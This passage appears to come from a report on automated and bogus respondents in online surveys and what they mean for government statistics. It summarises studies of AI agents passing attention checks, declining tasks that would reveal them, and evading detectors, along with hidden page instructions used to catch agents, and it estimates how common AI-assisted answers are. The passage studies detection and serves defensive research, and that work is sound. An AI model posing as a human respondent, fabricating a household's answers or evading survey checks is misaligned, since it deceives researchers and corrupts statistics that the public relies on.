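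In February 2022, the researchers asked 569 people from a fourth opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate one class of nuclear submarine. The US Navy has four of these vessels, so the true share is about zero. Yet 5.3 percent said yes. The share was 12.1 percent among those who gave their age as under 30 and 23.7 percent among those who said they were Hispanic. The questionnaire had only 14 questions, so fatigue is unlikely to explain these answers.

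People who lie about submarines may also lie about their age and ethnicity. Kennedy's lecture *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* gives three possible reasons why people falsely claim to be Hispanic: they want to qualify for more surveys, they tend to say yes, or they click at random. The 2021 questionnaire listed the most recent birth years first, so anyone who picked from the top of the menu was recorded as young.

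Weighting assumes that respondents are who they say they are. When Kennedy and colleagues removed everyone who said they received all four benefits and reweighted the samples, the average error of the opt-in panels fell from 6.8 to 5.4 points, still almost twice the 2.8 points of the panels recruited by address. Better weighting variables would not fix false answers, though they could reduce the part of the error that comes from real respondents being unrepresentative.

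Three statisticians published comments on the study in the same issue. In his *Comments*, Brick (2024) points out that even 3.5 percent of the older respondents claimed the submarine license, so the problem extends beyond the two groups. He adds that a bigger opt-in sample does not reduce bias. Some researchers suggest discarding 15 to 50 percent of opt-in interviews, which Brick compares to a supplier hiding defects and leaving the customer to find them.

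Elliott's *Comments* (2024) describes an "arms race" between researchers and people who want to disrupt or influence their results. Sen's *Comments* (2024) suggests estimating each respondent's probability of being bogus and giving suspicious ones less weight. *Authors' response to comments* (2024) expresses doubt that this would help much with fraud, since some false data would stay in the estimate, but calls it a testable question.

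Online opt-in polls still have bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. Eighteen percent made at least one of four claims that almost nobody could truthfully make: using a made-up social media platform, receiving money from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, visiting the International Space Station or serving on a rare class of icebreaker. Staff who read the respondents' written answers classed only 1 percent as probably written by AI, though they could have missed subtler ones.

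These studies show that paying strangers to sign up attracts many people who don't care whether their answers are true. The studies are about false answers in general, and most of their evidence would fit a careless or dishonest person as well as a bot. An AI agent instructed to answer plausibly would presumably deny having been to the space station. So the 18 percent does not estimate how common AI agents are. A later section covers studies that try to estimate this.

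### Online panels recruited by address

Panels recruited by address block the easiest way in for automated respondents, because nobody can join without being selected. The research organization sends letters to a random sample of homes, and people who agree become members and take surveys online. But in the 2021 study, only 3 to 7 percent of the people originally approached completed the survey, after allowing for refusals and for members who had left.

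Recruiting respondents offline by random sampling can improve data quality substantially. A December 2023 opt-in poll reported that 20 percent of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* (2024) reports that Pew asked 5,140 members of its address-recruited panel the same question the following month, and 3 percent of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. Mercer says polls that recruit offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. He cites a 2023 study in which 8 percent of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent in probability-based panels.

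That test detects people who say yes to everything, but it would not detect a panel member who has a chatbot choose sensible answers. Kennedy, speaking for Pew in the 2026 Q&A, accepts that members could do this but argues that scale matters most, since nobody can open a hundred accounts. This is a good argument about fraud for profit, but it hardly applies to several hundred members who each use a chatbot because the surveys are dull.

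The panels recruited by address also had some unexplained errors of their own. In rigorous surveys, people more often forget or hide a benefit than invent one. Brick cites a study of food aid in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, where 18 percent of recipients failed to report it and 1.3 percent of everyone else reported it falsely. His formula for the resulting bias is

bias = (1 − true share) × false yes rate − true share × false no rate

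With a true share of 11.1 percent, the net error is 0.889 × 1.3 − 0.111 × 18, or about −0.8 percentage points, so a survey with those error rates would report about 10.3 percent. The address-recruited panels reported 14 to 19 percent, which is above the true share.

In their response, Kennedy and colleagues write that they know of no theory that predicts this. They suspect that it comes from answering online and taking many surveys. Kennedy's lecture includes another example, in which 33 percent of adults had a retirement account according to the benchmark, compared with 46 percent in the opt-in panels and 51 percent in the address-recruited ones. An agency that moves a household survey online could see similar gaps even if no responses were automated. It should be slow to blame bots for them or to assume that random selection has made the answers accurate.

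### Invitation codes and interviewers

An invitation-code survey has the same protection at entry. It ranks as less exposed than a panel because a household answers only once or a few times, often for little or no payment, and so has little reason to set up a system for cheating. A panel member who receives two paid surveys a month has slightly more reason. The difference is small, and it could reverse for a compulsory survey, since panel members who don't want to answer can leave.

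The main risk is that a selected household has AI fill in its form. A chatbot is hardly worth using for this, because pasting in a question about whether anyone in the home worked last week takes longer than answering it. With an AI agent that can operate a browser, the resident only has to supply the link, the code and perhaps a few facts about the family. The agent then has to fill in whatever the resident left out, such as a teenager's hours of work. Residents already answer for each other and sometimes guess, but an agent could guess for the whole household.

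NORC reports that answers from language models vary less than people's answers do. If many of these households used the same popular assistant, their invented answers could lean in the same direction. A political operator would want this effect, but it could occur without anyone trying to manipulate the survey.

Interviewer surveys are the hardest for automated respondents to reach because the respondent would have to hold a conversation. The risk shifts from the household to the agency's own staff. An interviewer who invented interviews to avoid difficult visits used to have to make up each family, its jobs and its job searches, and might repeat patterns that supervisors could notice. A chatbot can produce varied and consistent families in seconds. One dishonest interviewer could also falsify responses for many homes, unlike a dishonest resident. But the agency knows who its interviewers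 are, can take action against them and can reinterview some households, so few people can cheat this way and doing so is risky.

### Where exposed data enter government work

Headline figures such as the unemployment rate come from the less exposed designs. Governments also use the more exposed designs, but usually for lower-stakes work.

Statistics Canada has collected data directly from volunteers. In a paper for the 2019 World Statistics Congress, Stéphane and colleagues describe how the agency asked the public for the GPS locations of dwellings, and then for the price of cannabis in the months before Canada legalized it in 2018. The cannabis project, StatsCannabis, received over 20,000 entries. The agency then set up a permanent crowdsourcing service, with short questionnaires that any visitor to its website can complete. Stéphane and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of such data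 is difficult to assess and nearly impossible to measure.

They report no fraud in either project, but an agency that can't measure data quality might not notice it. Staff judged the cannabis prices reasonable because they fell within the expected range. That check would catch an entry of $900 a gram but not a typical price supplied by a chatbot.

A paper by Beaumont and colleagues on weighting Statistics Canada's crowdsourced data appeared in the same 2024 issue of the agency's *Survey Methodology* as the study of bogus respondents. Weighting can't correct invented answers in crowdsourced data either, but Kennedy and colleagues caution against treating Beaumont's data like those from commercial panels, where respondents can earn money by cheating. Crowdsourcing volunteers are unpaid, so they have less reason to lie.

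The best-known official failure is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's study of bleach drinking. Kennedy and colleagues cite work that traces its high figures to bogus respondents in an opt-in sample. Such samples are worst for measuring rare behavior. If 1 percent of people do something and 5 percent of respondents say yes to everything, most reported cases are false.

Agencies also use volunteers to test questionnaires, as BLS did when adapting the CPS for the web. Automated answers to these tests would not enter any published figure, but they could mislead the designers. A language model may understand a badly worded question that confuses real people, and the agency might then keep the question.

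Health research is a third route. The e-cigarette survey was meant to show how people's habits change under regulation, and a regulator using its first version would have relied mostly on invalid responses.

Departments also commission opinion research from private firms. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (2024), for example, published the results of two online tracking surveys of about 2,250 people each. The Department of National Defence's *2023-2024 Online Disinformation Advertising Campaign Evaluation Tool* (2024) reports surveys of 1,000 Canadians before and after an advertising campaign. How exposed such surveys are to automated respondents depends on how the contractor recruits participants.

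Under Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standards for the Conduct of Government of Canada Public Opinion Research* (2020), a contractor that uses a non-probability sample may not call it representative or give a margin of error. A contractor that recruits people through websites or social media must explain how it will confirm that they are eligible and authentic. Panel members normally can't take a federal survey within 30 days of taking another through the same panel, which also limits what one false account can do. The standards were published two years before ChatGPT was released, and they do not cover surveys that departments run themselves.

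### A checklist applied to two surveys

The questions below are enough for a first assessment. The examples are StatsCannabis and the CPS with its planned web option.

| Question | StatsCannabis | CPS with a web option |
|---|---|---|
| Who can answer? | Any member of the public | Residents of selected addresses |
| How many false responses can one person send? | As many as the site accepts | One household's, for up to eight months |
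| What would they gain? | Amusement, or influence over a price estimate | About ten minutes a month, and a gift card if there is one |
| Does anyone see or hear the respondent? | No | Only when an interviewer collects the answers |
| What could reveal a false figure? | Prices outside the expected range | Payroll records for employment, but little for job searches |
| What depends on the figure? | A picture of an illegal market | Interest rates and hiring decisions |

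One determined person could easily have manipulated StatsCannabis, and its best protection was that few people had a reason to try. The same method would be a poor way to measure anything that investors or political campaigns care about. An agency running a similar collection should first check for repeated entries from the same source.

One person could do very little to distort the Current Population Survey (CPS). The main risk would be many unconnected households each having a bot fill in their one genuine form, which checks for repeated entries would not detect. The effect would depend on how many households did this and whether the invented answers differed from the true ones. Agencies can't learn either from the sample design.

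## Whether AI systems can pass as human respondents

An AI agent can corrupt a survey only if its answers pass the checks researchers use to remove bad data. Sean Westwood (2025) tested this in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* by giving OpenAI's o4-mini model the questions that survey companies and academics use to catch bots and careless respondents. The model passed nearly all of them. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study and later gave it a prize, but survey researchers still disagree about how much it proves.

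### Westwood's experiment

Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, ran each test 300 times. Each time, the model answered as a different invented person. A program drew that person's age, race, education, income, party and state at random, using census estimates. On 20 attention checks that Westwood collected from four academic papers, the model got 10 of 6,000 trials wrong.

He also used questions meant to separate AI from people. In one, he told respondents to type 17 if they were human and the first five digits of pi if they were a language model. In others, he set tasks that are easy for an AI but too hard for most people, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN or reciting the Constitution. Researchers call these reverse shibboleths because a correct answer reveals that the respondent is an AI. The model declined nearly all of them. It did worst on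 a calculus problem, which it attempted in 11.7 percent of trials.

| Test | What a researcher expects from a person | The model's result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attention checks | The right answer | Right in 99.8% of trials |
| "If you are human type the number 17" | 17 | 17 in every trial |
| Impossible claims, such as having visited the moon | No | No in every trial |
| Six tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people | Declining | Declined in 97.7% of trials |
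| Capitals of the 50 states | Many wrong answers | 74.8% right |
| Need for Chaos, a psychological scale | Answers that go together (α of about 0.7 or more) | α of 0.49 |

The AI respondent was least convincing on the state capitals and the Need for Chaos scale. Westwood calls its 74.8 percent score on the capitals unrealistically high for ordinary people. But scores ranged from 30.0 percent for personas who had not finished high school to 95.5 percent for those with a postgraduate degree, so some individual results would have looked believable.

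The Need for Chaos scale measures how much people want to see the existing order torn down. Psychologists judge whether the answers to such a scale hang together with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more than the separate items do, and α approaches 1. When the items are unrelated, α is near 0. The model rejected almost everything on this scale, averaging 1.14 on a range from 1 to 7, and never endorsed two of the items, so there was hardly any variation for the items to share. Westwood suspects safety training was responsible. He found that a small change to the instructions fixed the problem, but he reported the original result.

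On another scale, which measures how much people enjoy thinking, α was 0.99. Real people are rarely that consistent. But neither oddity would help an agency detect AI responses in a labor force survey, which has no reason to ask about chaos or state capitals.

A more important weakness for official statistics is that AI-generated responses can be believable individually but misrepresent the population as a group. Westwood wanted questionnaires that a reasonable researcher would accept one at a time, and he does not claim that together they match the population. None of his personas under 30 owned a home, while 94.3 percent of those over 65 did, so a housing survey completed this way would find no young homeowners. When he reran a published experiment on attitudes to war, 23 percent of the personas supported a US strike on a democracy, compared with 41 percent of the real people in an earlier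 study.

### What a pass is worth

Passing an attention check is evidence that a respondent is human only if AI agents fail the check more often than people do. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 20 of them from AI agents, if 5 percent of the people fail the checks through carelessness and none of the agents do, deleting the failures removes 49 people and no agents. The agents' share rises from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. The increase is small, but the researcher now trusts the data more even though a larger share of it comes from agents.

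Survey research has long assumed, in Westwood's words, "that a coherent response is a human response", but his results make that assumption hard to defend. Andrew Gordon, a Prolific researcher who thinks Westwood's warning is overblown, got a similar result. He told Retraction Watch that when his team ran three AI chatbots through a survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures of data quality. Attention checks remain useful for catching scripted bots and inattentive people.

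An AI system doesn't need to be advanced to pass as a human respondent. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, built a mock survey website and ran three small, freely downloadable models through it 600 times on a single computer. The models passed the attention checks in every run they finished. They could not process images, but they usually chose the right one when a question asked for it, because the page's code contained text describing each image.

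When Panda and colleagues replaced those descriptions with meaningless labels, the models' accuracy on the picture questions fell toward the 50 percent expected from guessing. One model that could process images lost much less accuracy, but two other such models never completed the survey. An agency couldn't simply make the same change, because blind respondents use software that reads the descriptions aloud.

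Asking the same questions twice would not reliably expose an AI respondent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) put the same 30 simulated respondents through its questions 20 times with each of 31 models. On a standard measure of agreement between repeats, 23 models matched or beat the published figure for people, 0.78. The paper cautions that answering consistently is different from answering like a human. A statistical agency has a better chance of catching an AI respondent if it checks web responses by phone, because the resident who picks up may not know what the AI wrote.

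### What the experiment left out

Westwood's main tests covered only the system's answers. To save time, he generated them without using the survey website, and he included a full run through the website only as an example. The system did not have to join a panel, keep an account in good standing, wait for an invitation to a particular survey or obtain a letter with an invitation code. Westwood acknowledges part of this, noting that anyone trying to skew a poll would need to create accounts and have the panel select them.

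Rothschild and colleagues' main complaint is that Westwood's study does not test the monitoring that panel companies do behind the scenes. They are right, although Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) states that he tested every AI detection method in use and that all of them failed. The paper covers published attention checks and several other kinds of question.

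Rothschild and colleagues also object, too broadly, that nobody can verify Westwood's central claims because he withheld his code. He posted the code that generates the answers and repeats the analysis, and held back only the scripts that enter answers into a survey website, to avoid handing out a tool for fraud. Other teams have since been able to test his method of answering, but they can't check how well his system operates a real web form without being detected.

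The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap, and Westwood lists it among his study's limitations. Gordon argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that without one, the system looks human only by its author's own definition. Gordon also argues that a real fraudster couldn't keep adjusting the instructions until the giveaways disappeared. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run the system against Prolific's detection tool. Westwood declined to collaborate on Prolific's study, pointing out that the company has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't examine its tool. Westwood keeps his submission scripts private and Prolific keeps its detector private, so neither can fully check the other.

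### Retests against real people

An independent comparison from October 2026 partly supports both sides. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey containing 12 AI detection tests to 211 people in person, to be sure each was human. They then gave it to three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus) and to agents that outside experts built for the purpose.

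Several of the 12 tests were useless, either because they caught almost no agents or because more than 16 percent of the people failed them. Zhang and colleagues kept the five that worked best and flagged any respondent who failed at least one.

| Who completed the survey | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| People, in person | 2.4% |
| Three commercial agents with brief instructions | 100% |
| The same agents working alone, with instructions adapted from Westwood's | 100% |
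| Comet, with a person assisting | 100% |
| Manus, with a person assisting | 96.7% |
| Atlas, with a person assisting | 66.7% |
| Six purpose-built agents whose designers had not seen the survey | 100% |
| One purpose-built agent whose designer knew every test | 0% |

The results for agents include only runs in which the agent finished the survey. The designer of the agent that escaped detection did not try to get past one of the five tests, a check on browser activity, so the 0 percent covers only the other four. Zhang and colleagues don't think such agents will be common. This one took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

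That argument works for fraud that aims to make money, but it is weaker for someone who wants to change an official figure, since fifty responses at $6.23 each would cost about $310. Getting access to fifty selected homes would be far harder. It also matters that the designer knew the tests in advance. Agencies publish their questionnaires but don't have to publish every check that runs alongside them, and Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

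Cost is a weak barrier to using AI agents to complete surveys. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compares nine agent set-ups, each of which completed the same survey 40 times, with 3,242 people on Prolific. Three of the set-ups ran entirely on a local computer, with no fees beyond electricity. The most expensive commercial set-up cost $1.81 per survey. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all.

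Rilla and colleagues found that AI agents' ratings on numerical scales, such as how much they trusted AI, were fairly close to people's. The agents' written answers differed much more, and those from free local models differed the most. Household surveys ask for little writing, so they collect few of the answers that showed the clearest differences.

Models have also improved a lot since o4-mini. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, compared 914 people on Prolific with 12 language models, including ChatGPT 6 Astra, and a version of Westwood's system, using 11 questions from research on mistakes and biases in human judgment. One question is which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, has more days when over 60 percent of the babies are boys. The smaller one does, because the percentage varies more when there are fewer births, but many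 people say that the two are about the same.

Dgani and colleagues trained a standard statistical classifier on the whole pattern of replies, rather than scoring answers as right or wrong, and tested it each time on an AI model it had not seen in training. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen AI respondent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUC was 0.993, and the AUC for Westwood's system was 0.983. The classifier did as well with three questions as with eleven.

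A system that passes nearly every attention check can still produce a recognizably nonhuman pattern of answers. However, the comparison group came from Prolific and not from supervised interviews, so a few of its members may have used AI. Only Westwood's system was designed to impersonate survey respondents, so the test is weaker evidence of what the newest models could do with the same preparation. Asking about hospital births would also be hard to justify in a labor force survey.

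### Tasks that measure behavior

Psychologists had hoped that experiments measuring reaction times were safer than questionnaires, because a program would have to imitate how people perceive and respond as well as what they say. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (February 2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues reported suspicious data from an online attention experiment with 39 Prolific participants. People's reaction times normally bunch up at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses. A few participants' times instead formed an almost perfect bell curve, much like data from a simple simulation.

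Another researcher, Andrey Chetverikov, showed that these markers can't establish that bots were present, and the group conceded the point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*. But the same letter presents videos of bots completing three typical behavioral experiments. The bots were created only by prompting a language model.

AI agents can complete a task more easily than they can imitate how people do it. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent complete a reading experiment in which participants build each sentence by choosing between two words at a time. The agent's average speed and accuracy were very close to those of people, but it slowed down more than people do at the ends of sentences and did not slow down at a grammatically difficult point where people do. A classifier using these details identified every agent without flagging any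 people. It still caught 90 percent after the researchers told the agent to imitate people on all the measures involved.

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four inexpensive models attempt ten psychology experiments in a web browser, ten times each. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed all the completion checks, mostly because the agent declared the task finished when it wasn't. In the sessions with enough data, the models always preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas, as people do, but they never did better than chance at recognizing pictures they had already seen. A stronger model, gpt-5.6-sol, finished more of the tasks and reproduced more of the human patterns, but Fernandez and colleagues ran it only once on each task.

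The agents were best at copying preferences, such as sparing the young, so opinion questions are a poor way to tell them from people. They were also up to about ten times slower to respond than people, which might help an agency notice them, although a household that stops to find a payslip is slow too.

*Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026), a paper from eating disorder research, lists similar remaining differences. ChatGPT's agent did not behave like a person in video tasks, online games, open-ended answers or reCAPTCHA, Google's test for automated visitors. The list is from February 2026 and may already be out of date. Few of these tasks would suit a ten-minute government survey, and each extra puzzle gives reluctant households another reason to stop.

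### A selected household that delegates its form

Westwood calculates how few fake responses would flip a close election poll, but qualifies this by describing address-based samples as "likely being immune" to manipulation. He is discussing manipulation by outsiders who want to skew a poll, and he is probably right about them.

Suppose instead that the CPS already has its web option, and Ms. Jenkins gives the link and her code to an AI agent. Address-based sampling would not stop her. Westwood similarly says that identity checks can't guarantee that a human completes the survey after one has started it.

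The assisted runs in the study by Zhang and colleagues are the closest experiments so far to Ms. Jenkins's situation. They include the lowest detection rate for any commercial agent, 66.7 percent, though the researchers say a flaw in their survey's design may have lowered it. Ms. Jenkins would probably make no effort to hide her use of an agent, which should make it easier to spot. Xu and Malkin found that commercial agents often identify themselves or decline a survey. But the agency would have to build tests into its form to notice the rest, and the most effective test in the study by Zhang and colleagues examined typing, which is rare in a form made up mostly of buttons.

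None of these experiments measured whether the answers were true, which is what matters for official statistics. Westwood's personas are invented, so there is no real rent or number of children to compare their answers with. If a respondent tells the agent that a teenager in the household has not applied for any jobs, and the agent ticks the right box, the unemployment rate is unaffected. But if the respondent doesn't provide that information and the agent enters whatever is typical for a teenager, the answer is fabricated even though it passes every check. An agency could measure how often agents fabricate answers by asking volunteer households to let an agent complete the form, then sending an interviewer to ask the same questions about the same week.

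## Estimating what share of responses is automated

An AI agent that can pass a survey's checks affects official statistics only if people use it. In one large 2026 study, tests flagged at most 1 percent of responses on every platform covered except MTurk. In another, between 6 and 41 percent of respondents failed the tests, depending on the platform. Much of the gap comes from how the tests work. Any test flags some genuine people and misses some agents, so the share of responses it flags is not the share that is automated.

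### Correcting the flagged share

Flagged responses are a mixture of automated responses that the test caught and human responses that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the earlier example, a test with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent flagged 65 of 1,000 responses, or 6.5 percent, though only 20 came from AI agents. The correction gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2 percent, which matches the true share. Using the uncorrected 6.5 percent would overestimate the automated share more than threefold. If the flagged share is lower than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which is best read as no sign of automation.

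The accuracy of the correction depends on the two rates used in it, and when the test is weak, small errors in those rates can change the estimate a lot. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a pilot at Prolific in which 32 percent of AI agents and 14 percent of people failed ordinary attention checks. Suppose 16 percent of respondents in a survey fail the same checks. The estimated automated share is (16 − 14) / (32 − 14), or about 11 percent. If the true failure rate among people were 15 percent, the estimate would drop to about 6 percent. With a test that caught every agent, the same one-point error would change the estimate by only about one point.

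### How much a pilot can prove

Researchers estimate the two rates in a pilot by trying the test on people they are sure are human and on agents they run themselves. Prolific's own detection tool flagged none of the 124 people in its pilot, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent. At that rate, the chance of flagging none of 124 people is 0.976 multiplied by itself 124 times, or about 5 percent, the usual cutoff for ruling a rate out. When a pilot flags nobody, dividing 3 by the number of people tested gives approximately this upper limit.

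| People tested, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 124 | 2.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agency that expects about 1 percent of its responses to be automated would need to test thousands of people, because otherwise false alarms could account for every response it flags.

Prolific recruited its human testers from among its own participants with the highest approval ratings, so they are practiced survey-takers, probably on fairly modern computers. A household survey also reaches people like an 85-year-old with an old tablet or a blind resident who uses a screen reader. A tool that looks for signs of automation might well flag such people more often, and the pilot did not provide data on them.

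The other half of the pilot has a similar limit. The tool caught all 125 agent runs, but these were 25 runs each of five agents: four commercial products and one that Prolific's engineers built to avoid detection. An agent caught 25 times out of 25 could still get through up to about 11 percent of the time. The small number of agents is a bigger problem. Even if the five were a random sample of all the agents in use, up to about 45 percent of agents could still be able to get past the tool. They were not a random sample, because nobody has a list of the agents that cheats use.

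Detection rates vary a lot between agents. One common test hides an instruction in the page where software can read it but people can't see it. Martherus reports in *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?* that the polling company Morning Consult ran OpenAI's Operator agent through a survey 100 times and that hidden instructions did not work on it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two tests of this kind each caught more than 40 percent of the commercial agents' runs. Applying the rate from one study to the agents in the other would therefore give a wrong estimate.

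### Two comparisons of survey platforms

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on MTurk as AI agents, and 1 percent or less everywhere else. The study recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms. Some of these platforms run their own panels, some are marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels, and some do both. The study identified agents with six behavioral indicators and an automated check of each respondent's software environment, which looks for signs that a program is operating the browser.

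One percent of a group of 400 is four responses. The pilot allows a false-positive rate of up to 2.4 percent, so the flags outside MTurk could all be false, though they could also all be real. Agents that the check can recognize could therefore account for anywhere from zero to about 1 percent of responses outside MTurk. The result doesn't measure agents that the check misses. On MTurk, even the highest false-positive rate the pilot allows leaves roughly 9 to 14 percent of responses automated.

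Gordon's team concluded that the flagged MTurk responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots rather than language models. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the responses were low in consistency, comprehension and honesty, unlike those of the chatbots that his team ran through the same survey.

Zhang and colleagues gave their five tests to smaller samples of 76 to 205 people on each of seven platforms. The table gives two corrected versions of their results. Both use the 2.4 percent failure rate of the people they tested in person. The first assumes that the tests catch every agent, and the second assumes that they catch 66.7 percent, the lowest detection rate for a commercial agent in the study.

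| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one test | Corrected, if the tests catch every agent | Corrected, if they catch 66.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 14.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 18.5% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 26.7% |
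| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 60.0% |

Even the corrected figures may be too high, because the formula assumes that people online fail the tests as rarely as people who answer in front of a research assistant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that online participants sometimes look up answers or paste text, which could make a human fail. The assumption matters most for platforms with few automated responses. If 5 percent of genuine online respondents failed, the estimate for Prolific would fall from 3.7 to about 1 percent, while the one for MTurk would fall only from 39.5 to about 38 percent.

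A test of typing patterns flagged only 1.5 percent of Prolific respondents. The total reached 6 percent mainly after Zhang and colleagues added a multiple-choice question with a hidden instruction to pick an unlikely option, which a bored person clicking at random could also pick. The difference between the 6 percent flagged on Prolific and the 2.4 percent flagged in person was not statistically significant.

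On MTurk, by contrast, the typing test alone flagged 37 percent, compared with none of the people tested in person. The test looks for typing that is unusually fast or even, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. Someone who copies an answer from ChatGPT could fail it while operating the browser by hand, and a check of the software environment would not flag them. This may explain part of the gap between the two studies' MTurk figures, since Xu and Malkin suspected AI assistance in over 80 percent of the MTurk responses they collected. The samples also differed. According to Retraction Watch, Gordon's team used participants with high approval ratings, and Zhang and colleagues had only 100 MTurk respondents, so their 41 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points.

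Both studies found heavy contamination on MTurk, and both are compatible with very few agents on Prolific. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so the worst figures describe a marketplace in decline. The studies conflict over the platforms in between. Nearly 20 percent of the Qualtrics panel failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, far more than the in-person failure rate can explain, while Gordon and colleagues found almost no agents on any platform but MTurk. Either many careless people are failing the tests, or the environment check is missing agents. Carelessness is the more likely explanation, because Gordon and colleagues found that people on marketplace platforms gave much worse answers than members of direct panels. Running both sets of tests on the same respondents would be a good way to find out.

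Morning Consult's own estimate is lower than either. Martherus searched a month of its interviews for traces of Operator, such as connections from data centers, and found them in about 0.01 percent. But the search was in 2025 and covered only one agent, and an agent running on someone's home computer would not leave most of those traces.

### How common AI-assisted answers are

The figures for AI-assisted responses vary even more. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people from an online research platform, and 34 percent said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Rilla and colleagues report that 45 percent of participants in one of their pilots copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That is an upper limit for AI use on that page, because people also paste for other reasons, but some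 of the answers were obviously machine-written.

Both numbers come from studies that asked people to write. They also count people rather than surveys, so someone who has used a chatbot once in five years counts as much as someone who uses one every day. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, and is the first study to observe the behavior directly instead of inferring it. In the study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly shared their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed studies. The researchers looked for ChatGPT conversations that took place during a study, then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

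Of these 408 workers, 68 percent had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study, but only 7,100 of the 712,930 responses they submitted between December 2022 and February 2026, or 1.0 percent, involved such help. The workers submitted an average of about 1,750 responses each, which gave them many chances to try it once. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted responses, and without them the rate was 0.4 percent. In 40 percent of the assisted responses, the worker had exchanged only one message with ChatGPT.

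Sehgal and colleagues also asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had used an AI tool to help complete a study, using a list experiment to make this easier to admit. In a list experiment, some people see three harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. Others see the same three plus the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.20 and the second 1.34, about 14 percent of people have used AI this way, though nobody knows who. The study's estimate was 14 percent, compared with 11 percent among people who answered a direct question. The difference was within the range of chance, so there is little sign that people lied when asked directly.

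The 1 percent figure could be too low or too high. Three-quarters of the 408 workers also used another chatbot more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not see those conversations. But they selected weekly ChatGPT users, who presumably use it for surveys more than other people do. The workers also chose to share their histories, although those who agreed to the second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. The records end in February 2026, so they provide little evidence about the newer agents that can fill in a form by themselves. There was no upward trend over the three years.

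In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) used keystroke records to compare what 928 Prolific participants typed with the text they submitted. About 9 percent submitted text that they could not have typed. Some of that text may have come from another person or a document rather than a chatbot.

| Estimate | What it counts | Method | Source |
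|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 45% | People who copied or pasted on one page | Paradata | Rilla and colleagues |
| 34% | People who used AI on open-ended questions | Self-report | Zhang, Xu and Alvero |
| 11–14% | People who had ever used AI on a Prolific study | Direct question and list experiment | Sehgal and colleagues |
| About 9% | People who submitted text they had not typed | Keystroke records | Asher and colleagues |
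| 1.0% | Responses in which ChatGPT supplied an answer | Donated chat histories | Sehgal and colleagues |

A household survey is closest to the last row, since each home answers once or a few times. But the workers in the table are paid by the task, and a household has much less reason to use a chatbot. Chatbots can also help with questions that have a fixed set of possible answers, such as a rating or a choice from a list, and a labor force questionnaire consists mostly of these. More than half of the assisted responses that Sehgal and colleagues found included such a question.

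### Asking people not to use AI

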